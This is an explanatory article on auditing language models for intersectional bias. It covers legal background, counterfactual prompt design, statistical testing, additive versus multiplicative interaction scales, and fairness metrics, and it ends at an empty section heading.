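# Testing whether language model disparities compound across gender, race, age and religion

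## What an intersectional test of a language model asks

An intersectional test of a language model checks whether the model treats people differently because of single attributes, such as race or gender, and because of combinations of them, such as being a Black woman. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written prompt. Organisations increasingly use these models to screen job applicants, recommend credit decisions and sort patients by urgency, so a difference in treatment can keep someone from getting an interview or a loan. A disparity is a difference in how a model treats two groups when everything else in the prompt is the same.

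Early research on fairness in machine learning mostly looked at one attribute at a time, comparing women with men or Black people with white people, as Gohar and Cheng note in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023). The case for looking at combinations of attributes is older and comes from American employment law.

### The lawsuit and Crenshaw's argument

Before 1970 the General Motors assembly plant in St. Louis employed one Black woman, a janitor. It also employed other women, none of them Black, in the room where workers made seats and upholstery. By late 1973 there were 155 Black women among about 8,500 employees, most of them hired that year. In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid off the newest workers first, and every Black woman in production lost her job. Five Black women sued, arguing that the "last hired, first fired" rule carried the company's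 earlier discrimination forward. This account comes from the opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977).

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri had already ruled against the women, holding that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed because General Motors had hired women for years. For the race claim, the judge suggested that they join another lawsuit pending against the company. He thought a combined claim would create a "super-remedy" and open the way to endless new protected classes. The appeals judges wrote that they did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but they upheld part of the result on other grounds.

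The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), she argued that the court had let white women stand for all women and Black men for all Black people, so that the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of one of those groups. She called this way of thinking a single-axis framework. She also made a stronger claim, that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Checking one attribute at a time can miss a harm even when that harm is no greater than the sum of the harms associated with each attribute. Much of the later difficulty in testing comes from confusing the two claims.

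Crenshaw recounts a second case, Moore v. Hughes Helicopter, where the obstacle was statistical. The plaintiff had figures showing a wide gap between men and women in supervisory jobs. The court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she was left with figures on Black women alone. Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts, and promoting just two would have brought them to the expected number. With a sample that small, she could not prove discrimination.

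The law has since changed. In 1994, a federal appeals court recognised that discrimination can be based on a combination of characteristics, and California's legislature affirmed that decision in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2025, according to JD Supra's *Senate Bill 1137*.

### Fair by gender, fair by race

The problem also has a simple arithmetical form. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and gender, and a system that accepts every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. The shares it accepts look like this:

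| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both genders | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system rejects every Black woman and every white man, yet the rate is 50% for both men and women, and for both Black and white people. Each of the four inner entries is a cell, meaning one combination of attribute values with the observations that carry it. The single-axis effect of gender, which is the change linked to gender when averaging over race, is zero here, as is the single-axis effect of race, so the unfairness appears only when the cells are compared.

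Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It can happen without anyone intending it, and they found similar violations when they ran standard learning methods on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises follow-up experiments in which common fairness algorithms often equalised treatment for each attribute alone but left substantial gaps for combined groups.

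*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known early test of this kind in AI, evaluated three commercial gender classifiers on face photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians. It compared error rates across four groups defined by skin type and gender. The classifiers misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The table above is an extreme case. A real system usually shows some disparity by gender and some by race, so researchers have to check whether Black women fare worse than the two disparities together would predict, not only whether they fare worst. Faring worse than predicted is roughly what researchers mean by compounding.

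### How researchers build the prompts

Buolamwini and Gebru had to find real faces, but a researcher testing a language model can invent people in the prompts. The basic tool is a set of counterfactual prompts, which are identical except for the identity they mention or signal. The method descends from correspondence audits, in which economists sent employers fictitious job applications that differed in the applicant's name.

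For example, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of job candidates for *AgentFairBench*. Each profile was 40 to 75 words long and left out pronouns, ages, locations and any school or employer that might hint at a group. The researchers made six prompts from each profile by placing a different name above it. The six names covered three racial groups (white, Black and Hispanic) and two genders. Each prompt told the model that it was an automated hiring screener and asked for a yes or no on an interview and a score from 0 to 100. Because only the name changes between the six prompts, any consistent difference in the model's answers must come from something about the name.

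Other designs vary more attributes at once. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test that uses a start-up pitch. It crosses two genders, six origin groups, three names per combination, two education levels and three university countries, which makes 216 versions of the founder. The researchers sent each version to the model 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls. This design is called full factorial because it includes every possible combination of the attributes' values.

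What the researcher records can take several forms:

- **A number.** Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, had models advise a software engineer on what starting salary to ask for, in dollars.
- **A yes or no.** In the same study, models told users with unexplained weight loss whether to see a doctor.
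- **The wording of a free answer.** *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) extracts the nouns and adjectives from a model's advice and computes how much more often each appears for one group than for another. A tester could use this to see, say, whether "family" turns up more in career advice to women.

A yes-or-no answer is easy to interpret but can miss small shifts in judgement. If a candidate is clearly qualified, a model can rate her several points lower and still answer yes. Morla and colleagues therefore made 10 of their 24 hiring profiles borderline, so that a small shift could change the decision.

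### Names and explicit labels

A prompt can signal identity indirectly, usually through a name, or state it outright. Tonneau and colleagues did both, with a note at the top of the prompt that either gave the user's name as Tyrone or described the user as a Black male. When they asked the models to infer the user's race, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from a first name, depending on the name list. So if a test that uses names finds no racial disparity, the model may not have registered the user's race. Morla and colleagues used first names with surnames, and in their check the intended race was identified almost perfectly. The surnames probably explain part of the gap between the two studies, and the option to answer "unknown" that Tonneau and colleagues gave their models may also contribute.

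The choice of cue can also change a test's conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues compared names, labels, dialect and past conversations across nine task-model pairs. In eight of the nine, at least two of these cues showed racial disparities in opposite directions. Dialect often departed from the majority direction, while names rarely did. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models showed less net bias when people in the prompt had cultural names than when they were explicitly labelled. Labels isolate the attribute, but few users introduce themselves that way. Names are more natural but also convey other information.

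That other information includes at least:

- **social class and familiarity**, which Morla and colleagues say no test with names can fully separate from race;
- **religion, nationality and even age**, as *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) points out;
- **length in tokens**, the fragments into which a model splits text. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examines how American first names differ on this count.

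People do not always read a name as the researcher intended, and *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) notes that what a name signals varies with language, culture and period.

This matters more for an intersectional test than for an ordinary one. Suppose the names chosen for Black women happen to suggest a poorer background than the names chosen for Black men. A model that reacts to class will then score Black women lower, and the result will look like an extra penalty for being both Black and a woman. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* treats class as a separate attribute by pairing names that suggest a lower class (Nayareth, Byron) with names that suggest a higher one (Agustina, Agustín). Using many names also helps. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 for each combination of race and gender, and three lists with little overlap produced almost the same pattern of responses.

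Morla and colleagues left age out because it is hard to signal through a name. They would have had to write it into the profile, which is a different kind of intervention from changing a name.

### The statistical vocabulary

Hosted language models often give different answers to the same prompt. When Morla and colleagues repeated identical calls, their main model returned the same score only 34.8% of the time. The group effects they detected were on other models, and were 0.16 to 0.31 times the size of this call-to-call noise. Distinguishing group effects from noise requires a few statistical ideas.

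**Standard error** is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a rate *m* measured on *n* answers, it is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*). *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to a model's accuracy on one group. If a model approves 70 of 100 applications, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. Halving it at the same approval rate would take 400 applications.

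A **confidence interval** turns this into a range. For the same 70 approvals, the 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true rate.

A **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. In the salary test, GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it took the user to be Black rather than white, with a p-value below 0.001. If the model's guess about race had no link to its advice, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand tries. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05 and a null result otherwise.

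**Power** is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Morla and colleagues calculated that they would need about fifty matched sets to reliably detect a moderate disparity (half a standard deviation), but they had 24 for hiring and 12 each for lending and medical triage. The same calculation can start from a study's sample size to find its minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect it would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

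**The multiple-testing problem** arises because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If researchers run 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold on a model with no disparities, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. They can correct for this by requiring smaller p-values, but that makes real disparities harder to detect. Looking for the widest gap has a similar effect. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two repeat runs, found it was 2.4 times as large and interpreted this as substantial disparity. They later proved that the ratio for six groups would be about 2.25 even with no disparity.

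### Three questions to bring to any result

The first question is what to compare each group with. Black women may do worse than white men, worse than white women and Black men, or worse than the separate effects of race and gender would predict when added together. They can do worst of the four groups even when their results exactly match that prediction.

The next question is how much data the test uses, and the number of calls can be a misleading measure. *Auditing a Moving Target* made 450 calls per model run for each combination of gender and origin, but those calls shared three names, and repeating a prompt doesn't show how the model would treat a fourth name.

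Finally, evaluators have to decide what to conclude when a test doesn't show that a model is unfair. Suppose a model must be right at least 70% of the time for every group, and it is right for 15 of the 25 people in one cell, or 60%. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to judge this. An optimist assumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, so it passes, because 25 people are too few to show that it is unfair. A pessimist starts by assuming that the model is unfair, and it fails because the data don't show that it is fair.

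## What "compounding" means

Suppose a model screens job applications from equally qualified people. It recommends an interview for 20% of white men, 10% of white women, 10% of Black men and 3% of Black women. The model clearly treats people differently by race and gender. Whether the two disadvantages compound is harder to say, because people use the word for at least five different claims:

| Claim about Black women | Compare their 3% with | True here? |
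|---|---|---|
| They fare worse than the reference group, white men | 20% | Yes |
| They fare worse than people with either attribute alone | 10% and 10% | Yes |
| They fare worse than the sum of the two disadvantages | 0% | No |
| They fare worse than the product of the two disadvantages | 5% | Yes |
| They face a different kind of treatment | No rate can settle this | Unknown |

The rate is 20% for white men and 10% for both white women and Black men. Under the sum, Black women would lose 10 percentage points for being women and another 10 for being Black, leaving 20 − 10 − 10 = 0%. Under the product, each disadvantage would halve the rate, leaving Black women at half of half of 20%, or 5%.

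A difference in kind might not appear in the rates. If the model's written feedback described only Black women as intimidating, that would be a distinct harm even if every group got the same number of interviews.

Compounding in the strict sense means that the combined disadvantage is larger than the sum of the separate ones. The disparities in the model above don't compound in that sense, although Black women do worst by a wide margin.

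### The interaction formula

The distance between a cell's result and its additive prediction is called the interaction. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the standard formula for a two-by-two table:

*interaction = both attributes − first attribute only − second attribute only + neither attribute*

For the hiring model this is 3 − 10 − 10 + 20 = +3 percentage points. The last term adds back the reference rate because both subtracted cells contain it, so subtracting them removes it once too often. Comparing effects gives the same number. Black women are 17 points below white men, the two separate disadvantages add to 20 points, and the difference is 3.

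Compounding gives a negative interaction when the outcome is something people want, such as an interview, and a positive one when the outcome is bad. VanderWeele and Knol give lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The additive prediction for people with both is 1.51%, so the interaction is about +3 percentage points and the two hazards compound.

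The face classifiers in *Gender Shades* also pass this test. *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) lists their error rates as 1.7% to 7.1% for lighter-skinned women, 0.7% to 12.0% for darker-skinned men and 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Even if one classifier had the highest rate for both of the first two groups, the additive prediction for darker-skinned women would be at most 19.1%, and all three classifiers had higher error rates than that.

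Researchers measure single-axis effects in different ways, which can confuse a reader who compares studies. The formula above takes the effect of gender among white applicants only, but a single-axis effect usually averages over race. With four groups of equal size, the hiring model accepts 10.75% of all applicants, 6.5% of women and 6.5% of Black applicants. The rate predicted from these averages for Black women is 6.5 + 6.5 − 10.75 = 2.25%, and their actual rate of 3% is 0.75 points higher. That difference is exactly a quarter of the 3 points given by the formula above. The two methods always agree on the sign in a balanced two-by-two table, but results of 0.75 and 3 points in different studies may describe the same effect.

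An interaction also describes the whole table, not a single cell. In the averaged version, Black women and white men are both 0.75 points above their predictions, and white women and Black men are both 0.75 points below. Because all four deviations are the same size, there is no arithmetic reason to call any one cell the exception. Researchers usually describe the result in terms of the most disadvantaged group because they set out to study that group.

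### Why "worse than each attribute alone" is too weak

Many audits of language models use a simpler rule, the single-attribute criterion. They report intersectional bias when a combined group fares worse than the groups defined by each of its attributes alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule can't distinguish compounding from disparities that simply add up.

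If each group has a single score, and being a woman lowers it by 5 points while being Black lowers it by 8, addition alone puts Black women 13 points down. This drop is larger than either effect alone, so the group meets the criterion without any interaction between gender and race.

Audits often record several numbers, and effects that only add can then look as if they compound. Rahul and colleagues imagine a model that rates people's anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. On a graph with the two scales as perpendicular axes, her distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5. This exceeds both 3 and 4, so an auditor who uses the criterion reports an intersectional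 effect where none exists.

Their Proposition 3.1 gives the exact condition under which this happens. Call the two shifts *u* and *v*, measured from the average over everyone. Write |*u*| for the length of a shift and *u·v* for the inner product, which you get by multiplying the two shifts scale by scale and adding the results. It is positive when the shifts point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point apart. The proposition is:

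*If there is no interaction, the combined group lies farther from the average than each attribute alone exactly when u·v > −½ × the smaller of |u|² and |v|².*

The proof takes four steps.

1. With no interaction, the combined group's shift is *u + v*.
2. Let *u* be the longer of the two shifts, or either one if they are equal. The combined group then meets the criterion exactly when |*u + v*| > |*u*|.
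3. Both sides are lengths, so squaring them preserves the inequality. The left side becomes |*u*|² + 2(*u·v*) + |*v*|², and the right side is |*u*|².
4. Subtracting |*u*|² from both sides leaves |*v*|² + 2(*u·v*) > 0, or *u·v* > −½|*v*|². Since *v* is the shorter shift, this is the stated condition.

In the example, *u·v* is zero, which is greater than −4.5, so the criterion is met. Two shifts of equal length meet the criterion if the angle between them is below 120 degrees. For lengths of 3 and 4, the limit is about 112 degrees. Two unrelated shifts measured on many scales will usually be close to a right angle, well below these limits. In synthetic answers that Rahul and colleagues built with no interaction, 75.5% of the combined groups still met the criterion.

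The criterion also misses real interactions. Suppose that being Muslim lowered the anxiety rating by 4 points instead of raising the depression rating. The +3 for being a woman and the −4 for being Muslim would nearly cancel, leaving a Muslim woman 1 point from the reference. An interaction of 1.5 points could put her at most 2.5 points from the reference, which is still less than 4, so the auditor would report nothing.

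The direction of an interaction matters even when the criterion is met. In the original example, an interaction of 1.5 points that pushes a Muslim woman further along the same line increases her distance from 5 to 6.5, while one of the same size at a right angle to that line increases it only to about 5.2. The second case may still be more interesting, because the combination then has an effect that neither attribute has alone, which is the closest these numbers come to showing a difference in kind rather than degree.

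None of this makes the criterion useless. It tells an auditor which group is worst off, and that group may need help first.

### What fairness metrics measure

Fairness researchers have also designed metrics for combined groups. The best known is differential fairness, defined in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018). It compares two cells by dividing one cell's probability of an outcome by the other's. A system is ε-differentially fair if this ratio lies between *e*^−ε and *e*^ε for every outcome and every pair of cells. Perfect equality gives ε = 0, and larger values mean wider gaps.

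The definition extends the 80% rule in US employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The hiring model at the start of this section has an ε of about 1.9, because white men's rate is 6.7 times Black women's.

*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) defines two closely related measures for recorded outcomes. Elift compares each cell with the whole population, while slift, or the impact ratio, compares the cells with each other. In the paper's example, which uses 1994 US census data, 30% of white men and 6% of Black women had a high income, a ratio of 5.

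A fourth metric, subgroup unfairness, comes from Kearns and colleagues. It multiplies the gap between a cell's rate and the overall rate by the cell's share of the population. Foulds and colleagues object that this discounts harm to small groups. They consider a system that gives a good outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The score is 0.175 if the minority is half the population but only about 0.007 if it is 1%, although the system treats the minority the same way in both cases. Differential fairness doesn't change with the group's size.

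All four metrics measure gaps, and none includes an additive prediction. The following two models show why that matters:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0 |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% | −30 points |

Model A has two ordinary disparities that add together, while Model B penalises only Black women. In both models, the highest rate is four times the lowest, so ε is about 1.39. ε alone therefore doesn't show which model has compounding.

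### The synthetic loan experiment

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested this weakness with invented data. They begin by separating four types of discrimination, and then build a dataset for each. The coefficients in the last column set how strongly gender, race and their combination affect the simulated decision:

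| Type | Single-axis effects | Interaction | Coefficients (gender, race, combination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | One | None | 2.00, 0, 0 |
| Multiple | Both | None | 0.85, 0.90, 0 |
| Intersectional | None | Present | 0, 0, 2.00 |
| Compounded | Both | Present | 1.00, 0.90, 1.18 |

Their example of the intersectional type is Parris v. Trinity College Dublin, an Irish case. They argue that age and sexual orientation together produced a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone.

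Their definition of "compounded" is broader than the strict sense of compounding because it allows the interaction to go in either direction. The hiring model from the start of the section has a gender effect, a race effect and an interaction of +3 points, so it would count as compounded under their definition, even though Black women there do slightly better than the sum of the two disadvantages would predict. A reader who sees "compounded discrimination" in a paper therefore needs to check which meaning the researchers intend.

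The experiment simulates loan decisions for applicants who differ in gender, race, education, income and savings. Kanubala and Valera generated 10,000 applicants for each of the four types of bias and another 10,000 with no bias. They calculated four metrics: elift, slift, subgroup unfairness and a measure of the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates. All four metrics were close to zero on the unbiased data. They were higher on the single-axis dataset, and increased further on the intersectional, multiple and compounded datasets, in that order. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics are more sensitive to addition than to interaction.

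That ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Its metrics were all rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the datasets, so it shows an order but not the size of the differences. The datasets also differ in how much bias they contain. For Black women, the coefficients add up to 1.75 in the multiple dataset, 2.00 in the intersectional one and 3.08 in the compounded one, so the compounded dataset would probably rank highest on any measure of gaps.

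Another problem is that the intersectional dataset has single-axis effects, so it isn't purely intersectional by the paper's own definition. Its combination coefficient affects only Black women, but they are half of all women and half of all Black applicants. Averaged over race, women therefore get different results from men.

In a second, more convincing part of the experiment, Kanubala and Valera increased the single-axis effects while holding the combination coefficient at zero, and then did the reverse. Every metric rose steadily both times, so a high score can come from either source, as the comparison of models A and B also shows. The results were similar when they trained a simple classifier on each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions, although some of those metrics were above zero even for the unbiased data.

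The metrics can still serve as standards of fairness, because a system with an ε of zero treats every cell alike and so has no single-axis disparities and no interaction. They are a poor guide only to where a disparity comes from, which matters to anyone deciding what to fix.

### The answer depends on the scale

The hiring model did better than the sum predicted and worse than the product predicted. This happens often, and a little algebra shows why. Let the reference rate be *r*, and let the two attributes change it by *a* and *b*. The two predictions for the combined group are:

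- **by addition**, *r + a + b*
- **by ratios**, (*r + a*)(*r + b*)/*r*, which multiplies out to *r + a + b + ab/r*.

The two predictions differ by *ab/r*. In the hiring example this is (−10 × −10)/20 = 5 points, the gap between 0% and 5%. The difference is zero only if *a* or *b* is zero, so if both attributes have any effect, the results can't match both predictions and there must be an interaction on at least one scale. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that merely saying an interaction exists is "relatively uninteresting", since it means only that both attributes matter.

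When both attributes raise the rate, or both lower it, *ab/r* is positive, so the ratio prediction is higher than the additive one. For a good outcome such as an interview, compounding means the actual rate is below the prediction, so it is easier to find with ratios. For a bad outcome, it means the actual rate is above the prediction, so it is easier to find with percentage points. In the lung cancer data, the ratio prediction is 5.8% and the additive prediction is 1.5%. The actual rate is 4.5%, so smoking and asbestos compound in percentage points but not in ratios.

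When disparities are measured as ratios, the result can depend on whether a screening decision is recorded as an acceptance or a rejection. The hiring model rejects 80% of white men, 90% of white women and of Black men, and 97% of Black women. Multiplying the ratios of the rejection rates gives a predicted rate of 101% for Black women, which is impossible, so they do better than predicted. If the same decisions are recorded as acceptances, they do worse than predicted.

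Log-odds avoid this reversal. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the logarithm of that number, and adding effects in log-odds is the same as multiplying them in odds. Counting rejections instead of acceptances only changes the sign. The four ways of judging the hiring model are:

| Scale | Prediction for Black women | Actual | Worse than predicted? |
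|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0% accepted | 3% accepted | No |
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 5% accepted | 3% accepted | Yes |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 101% rejected | 97% rejected | No |
| Log-odds | 4.7% accepted | 3% accepted | Yes |

Some interactions appear on every scale. VanderWeele and Knol call an interaction qualitative, or a crossover, when an attribute helps one group and harms another. In an extreme case, the fairness gerrymandering example of Kearns and colleagues, being a woman raises a white person's acceptance rate from 0% to 100% and lowers a Black person's from 100% to 0%. No change of scale can give those two effects the same sign. A crossover is therefore stronger evidence of an interaction than effects that differ only in size.

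Some researchers call any interaction "multiplicative" because regressions usually test for one by multiplying two attributes together. *Understanding unequal ageing*, a paper on health and the life course, uses the word this way. In an ordinary linear regression, however, such an interaction is a departure from the sum of the attributes' separate effects and doesn't involve ratios.

### Floors, ceilings and rounding

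In the hiring example, the additive prediction for Black women is an acceptance rate of 0%. No rate can be lower, so compounding in percentage points was impossible, however badly the model treated Black women. If each attribute had lowered the rate by 15 points instead of 10, the prediction would have been −10%, and even if the model had rejected every Black woman, their combined disadvantage would have seemed smaller than predicted. This problem, called a floor effect, is a particular risk when the reference group's success rate is already low.

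A ceiling can do the opposite and make penalties appear to compound when they don't. Suppose a model scores candidates from 0 to 100, and one candidate is so strong that she would get 110 if the scale allowed it. Each of two disadvantaged attributes takes off 8 points. With either one she would get 102, which the model still reports as 100. With both she gets 94. An auditor who sees 100 for neither attribute, 100 for each alone and 94 for both would wrongly conclude that the model penalises only the combination, because the ceiling hides the separate penalties.

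Rounding has a similar effect on questionnaires. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a model whose underlying answer to a question is 2.2, on a scale that allows only whole numbers. Each of two attributes adds 0.2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The recorded answers are 2, 2, 2 and 3, so the interaction is a full point although the underlying effects add exactly. In their simulations, rounding caused some departure from addition in nearly every combined group, though most of these departures were too small to detect.

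A yes-or-no answer rounds the model's score for a candidate to one of only two values. The score can drop because of one attribute and stay above the threshold for a yes, then drop further because of a second attribute and fall below it.

Whether such an interaction is real depends on what the researcher wants to know. An extra rejection affects the person turned away whether or not a threshold produced it, but the same result may not be evidence of how the model weighs identities. Psychologists have the same difficulty with memory tests. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* advises caution about interactions in the share of items people recall, because that share probably doesn't rise linearly with memory strength. The problem affects all interactions except crossovers, in which the effect of one factor reverses direction depending on the other.

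### Which scale suits which question

Percentage points are the right choice for counting how many people are affected. VanderWeele and Knol describe a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype, and from 4% to 9% in patients with another. Measured as a ratio, the drug works better in the first group, where it multiplies the cure rate by 2.5, than in the second, where it multiplies it by 2.25. But 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second, so a doctor with a limited supply should treat the second group.

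By the same logic, closing the hiring model's gender gap for white applicants would produce more interviews than closing it for Black applicants. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, white women get 100 fewer interviews than white men, and Black women get 70 fewer than Black men. Black women lose fewer in absolute terms because the race gap has already removed half of the interviews they could have lost.

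Ratios suit questions about proportional treatment. Being a woman cuts a white applicant's chances by half and a Black applicant's by 70%, and a lawyer applying the 80% rule would start from such figures. Ratios become unstable when the reference rate is close to zero, as the reference error rate was in *Gender Shades*.

Log-odds are useful when rates are near 0% or 100%, because predictions made on that scale never fall outside those limits. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, also uses log-odds. VanderWeele and Knol suspect that researchers mostly use this scale because their software reports it automatically. They cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% assessed interaction and only one reported it on the additive scale. For outcomes such as a recommended salary in dollars, plain differences are usually the easiest to interpret.

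VanderWeele and Knol advise reporting both additive and ratio measures, and publishing the rate for every cell so that readers can calculate the rest. Choosing the main scale before collecting data would also help. In an example like the hiring model, a researcher who chooses afterwards can pick the scale that supports the conclusion they prefer.

### Does an interaction capture intersectionality?

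Many scholars of intersectionality would say that these measures capture the wrong thing. Kong argues that the theory is about how systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism, work together, and that computer scientists have reduced it to combinations of attributes. Kong mainly criticizes calling an algorithm intersectionally fair once its outcomes are equal across those combinations. The objection applies equally to a test for interaction, which starts from the same table of outcomes.

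Kong argues that dividing people into finer groups reveals the face classifiers' high error rate for Black women but doesn't explain it. An explanation would have to cover the image collections dominated by white men, the underpaid workers who assembled such collections and had little say over their instructions, and the technology companies that employed few Black women as developers. Equalising the error rates wouldn't change any of these conditions.

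Researchers must also choose which attributes to combine. Thirty attributes with two values each produce more than a billion cells, most of them nearly empty. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by considering only groups that are large enough to analyse. Kong replies that some groups are small in the data because of oppression, so leaving them out is another form of gerrymandering. Comparing existing cells also would not reveal problems for groups that have no category at all. Kong cites the designer Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary person whose body triggers airport scanners because the operator must select either male or female.

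Kong's last argument is that equal rates can be unfair. If a philosophy department admits a third of its applicants from every group, and 30 white men and 3 Black women apply, it will admit 10 white men and 1 Black woman, and stay as white and male as before. Kong calls equalizing rates weak fairness, and reserves the term strong fairness for using algorithms to challenge oppression. But Kong accepts that equal treatment across combined groups is "a step forward".

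In public health, *Understanding unequal ageing* warns against treating the lack of an interaction as a refutation of intersectionality, which it describes as a framework for understanding differences and social power rather than a testable hypothesis. The health gap between a working-class Black woman of 55 and a middle-class white man of 25 can be very large even if the effects of class, race, gender and age only add together. *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, a systematic review, reports a wider concern that intersectionality loses its connection to Black feminist theory as it spreads across disciplines.

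The researchers who measure interactions mostly concede this. Rahul and colleagues describe their definition as "a working definition rather than the theory's own". They justify it with Crenshaw's remark that the combined experience exceeds the sum of its parts, which is at least partly a claim about quantities. Kanubala and Valera go further and treat non-additive discrimination as the core of the legal idea. They think existing metrics don't isolate interactions well enough, so they want more precise versions of the kind of metrics that Kong thinks measure the wrong thing.

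Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, show how the two positions can coexist. They analysed 15 rounds of a large US public opinion survey by the Pew Research Center and measured how far each group's answers differed from the population's. For people with two given identities, the difference was almost exactly the sum of the differences for each identity. Yet groups defined by three identities were 2.5 times as distinctive as groups defined by one, measured by squared distance from the population. Separate differences can therefore add up to put a group's answers far from the population's, without any interaction between identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that their additive benchmark "neither captures nor contradicts" the structural account. Their data cover only multiple-choice answers from one country.

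The working definition seems defensible as long as researchers limit their claims to what they tested. Counterfactual prompts give every candidate the same qualifications, which removes the unequal schooling, hiring and lending that Kong wants to examine. A negative interaction in interview rates shows that the model penalises Black women by more than the sum of its penalties for race and gender, in that task and on that scale, but not how the model came to do so. The results also cover only the attributes the researcher chose to cross, so a table of race and gender doesn't show how the model would treat a Black woman who is also poor.

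## How a departure from addition is tested

The interaction calculated from any four results is almost never exactly zero, because language models give different answers to the same prompt and react to details of a job application unrelated to identity. A test therefore has to determine whether the interaction is larger than this noise would produce if the effects of the two attributes simply added. Researchers can use several methods, which differ mainly in how they estimate the noise and how many cells they can handle.

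### Counterfactual quartets

The most direct design is the counterfactual quartet. A researcher writes one scenario and runs it four times: with neither attribute, with one, with the other and with both. Everything else in the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model scores five job applications from 0 to 100, and each application carries four identities in turn:

| Application | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman | Interaction |
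|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 69 | 70 | 62 | −5 |
| 2 | 55 | 54 | 51 | 49 | −1 |
| 3 | 83 | 80 | 81 | 80 | +2 |
| 4 | 64 | 62 | 61 | 53 | −6 |
| 5 | 47 | 45 | 46 | 44 | 0 |
| Average | 64.2 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 57.6 | −2 |

For application 1, the interaction is 62 − 69 − 70 + 72 = −5 points. A high score is good for the applicant, so a negative interaction means the penalties compound. On average, Black women score 6.6 points below white men, while the separate penalties for race and gender add up to only 4.6 points.

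The researcher can test whether noise could explain the extra 2 points by flipping the signs of the interactions. If gender and race only add, noise alone produced the −5 in application 1 and could just as easily have produced +5, and the same is true of the other applications. The four nonzero interactions can take plus and minus signs in 16 ways, and in 6 of them the total is at least as far from zero as the observed −10. The p-value is therefore 6/16, or 0.375, and five quartets are too few to show that this model compounds the two penalties.

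A quartet removes differences between scenarios. Application 3 is much stronger than application 5, but that extra strength raises all four of its scores and cancels out in the subtraction. But every pair of attributes needs its own prompts, so researchers have to decide in advance which pairs to examine.

All four versions are necessary. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 479,066 prompts that mention several attributes with the prompt it came from. Such a pair shows how much an added attribute changes the model's performance, but not whether it would change performance by the same amount for someone without the original attribute.

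### HInter's two-word swaps

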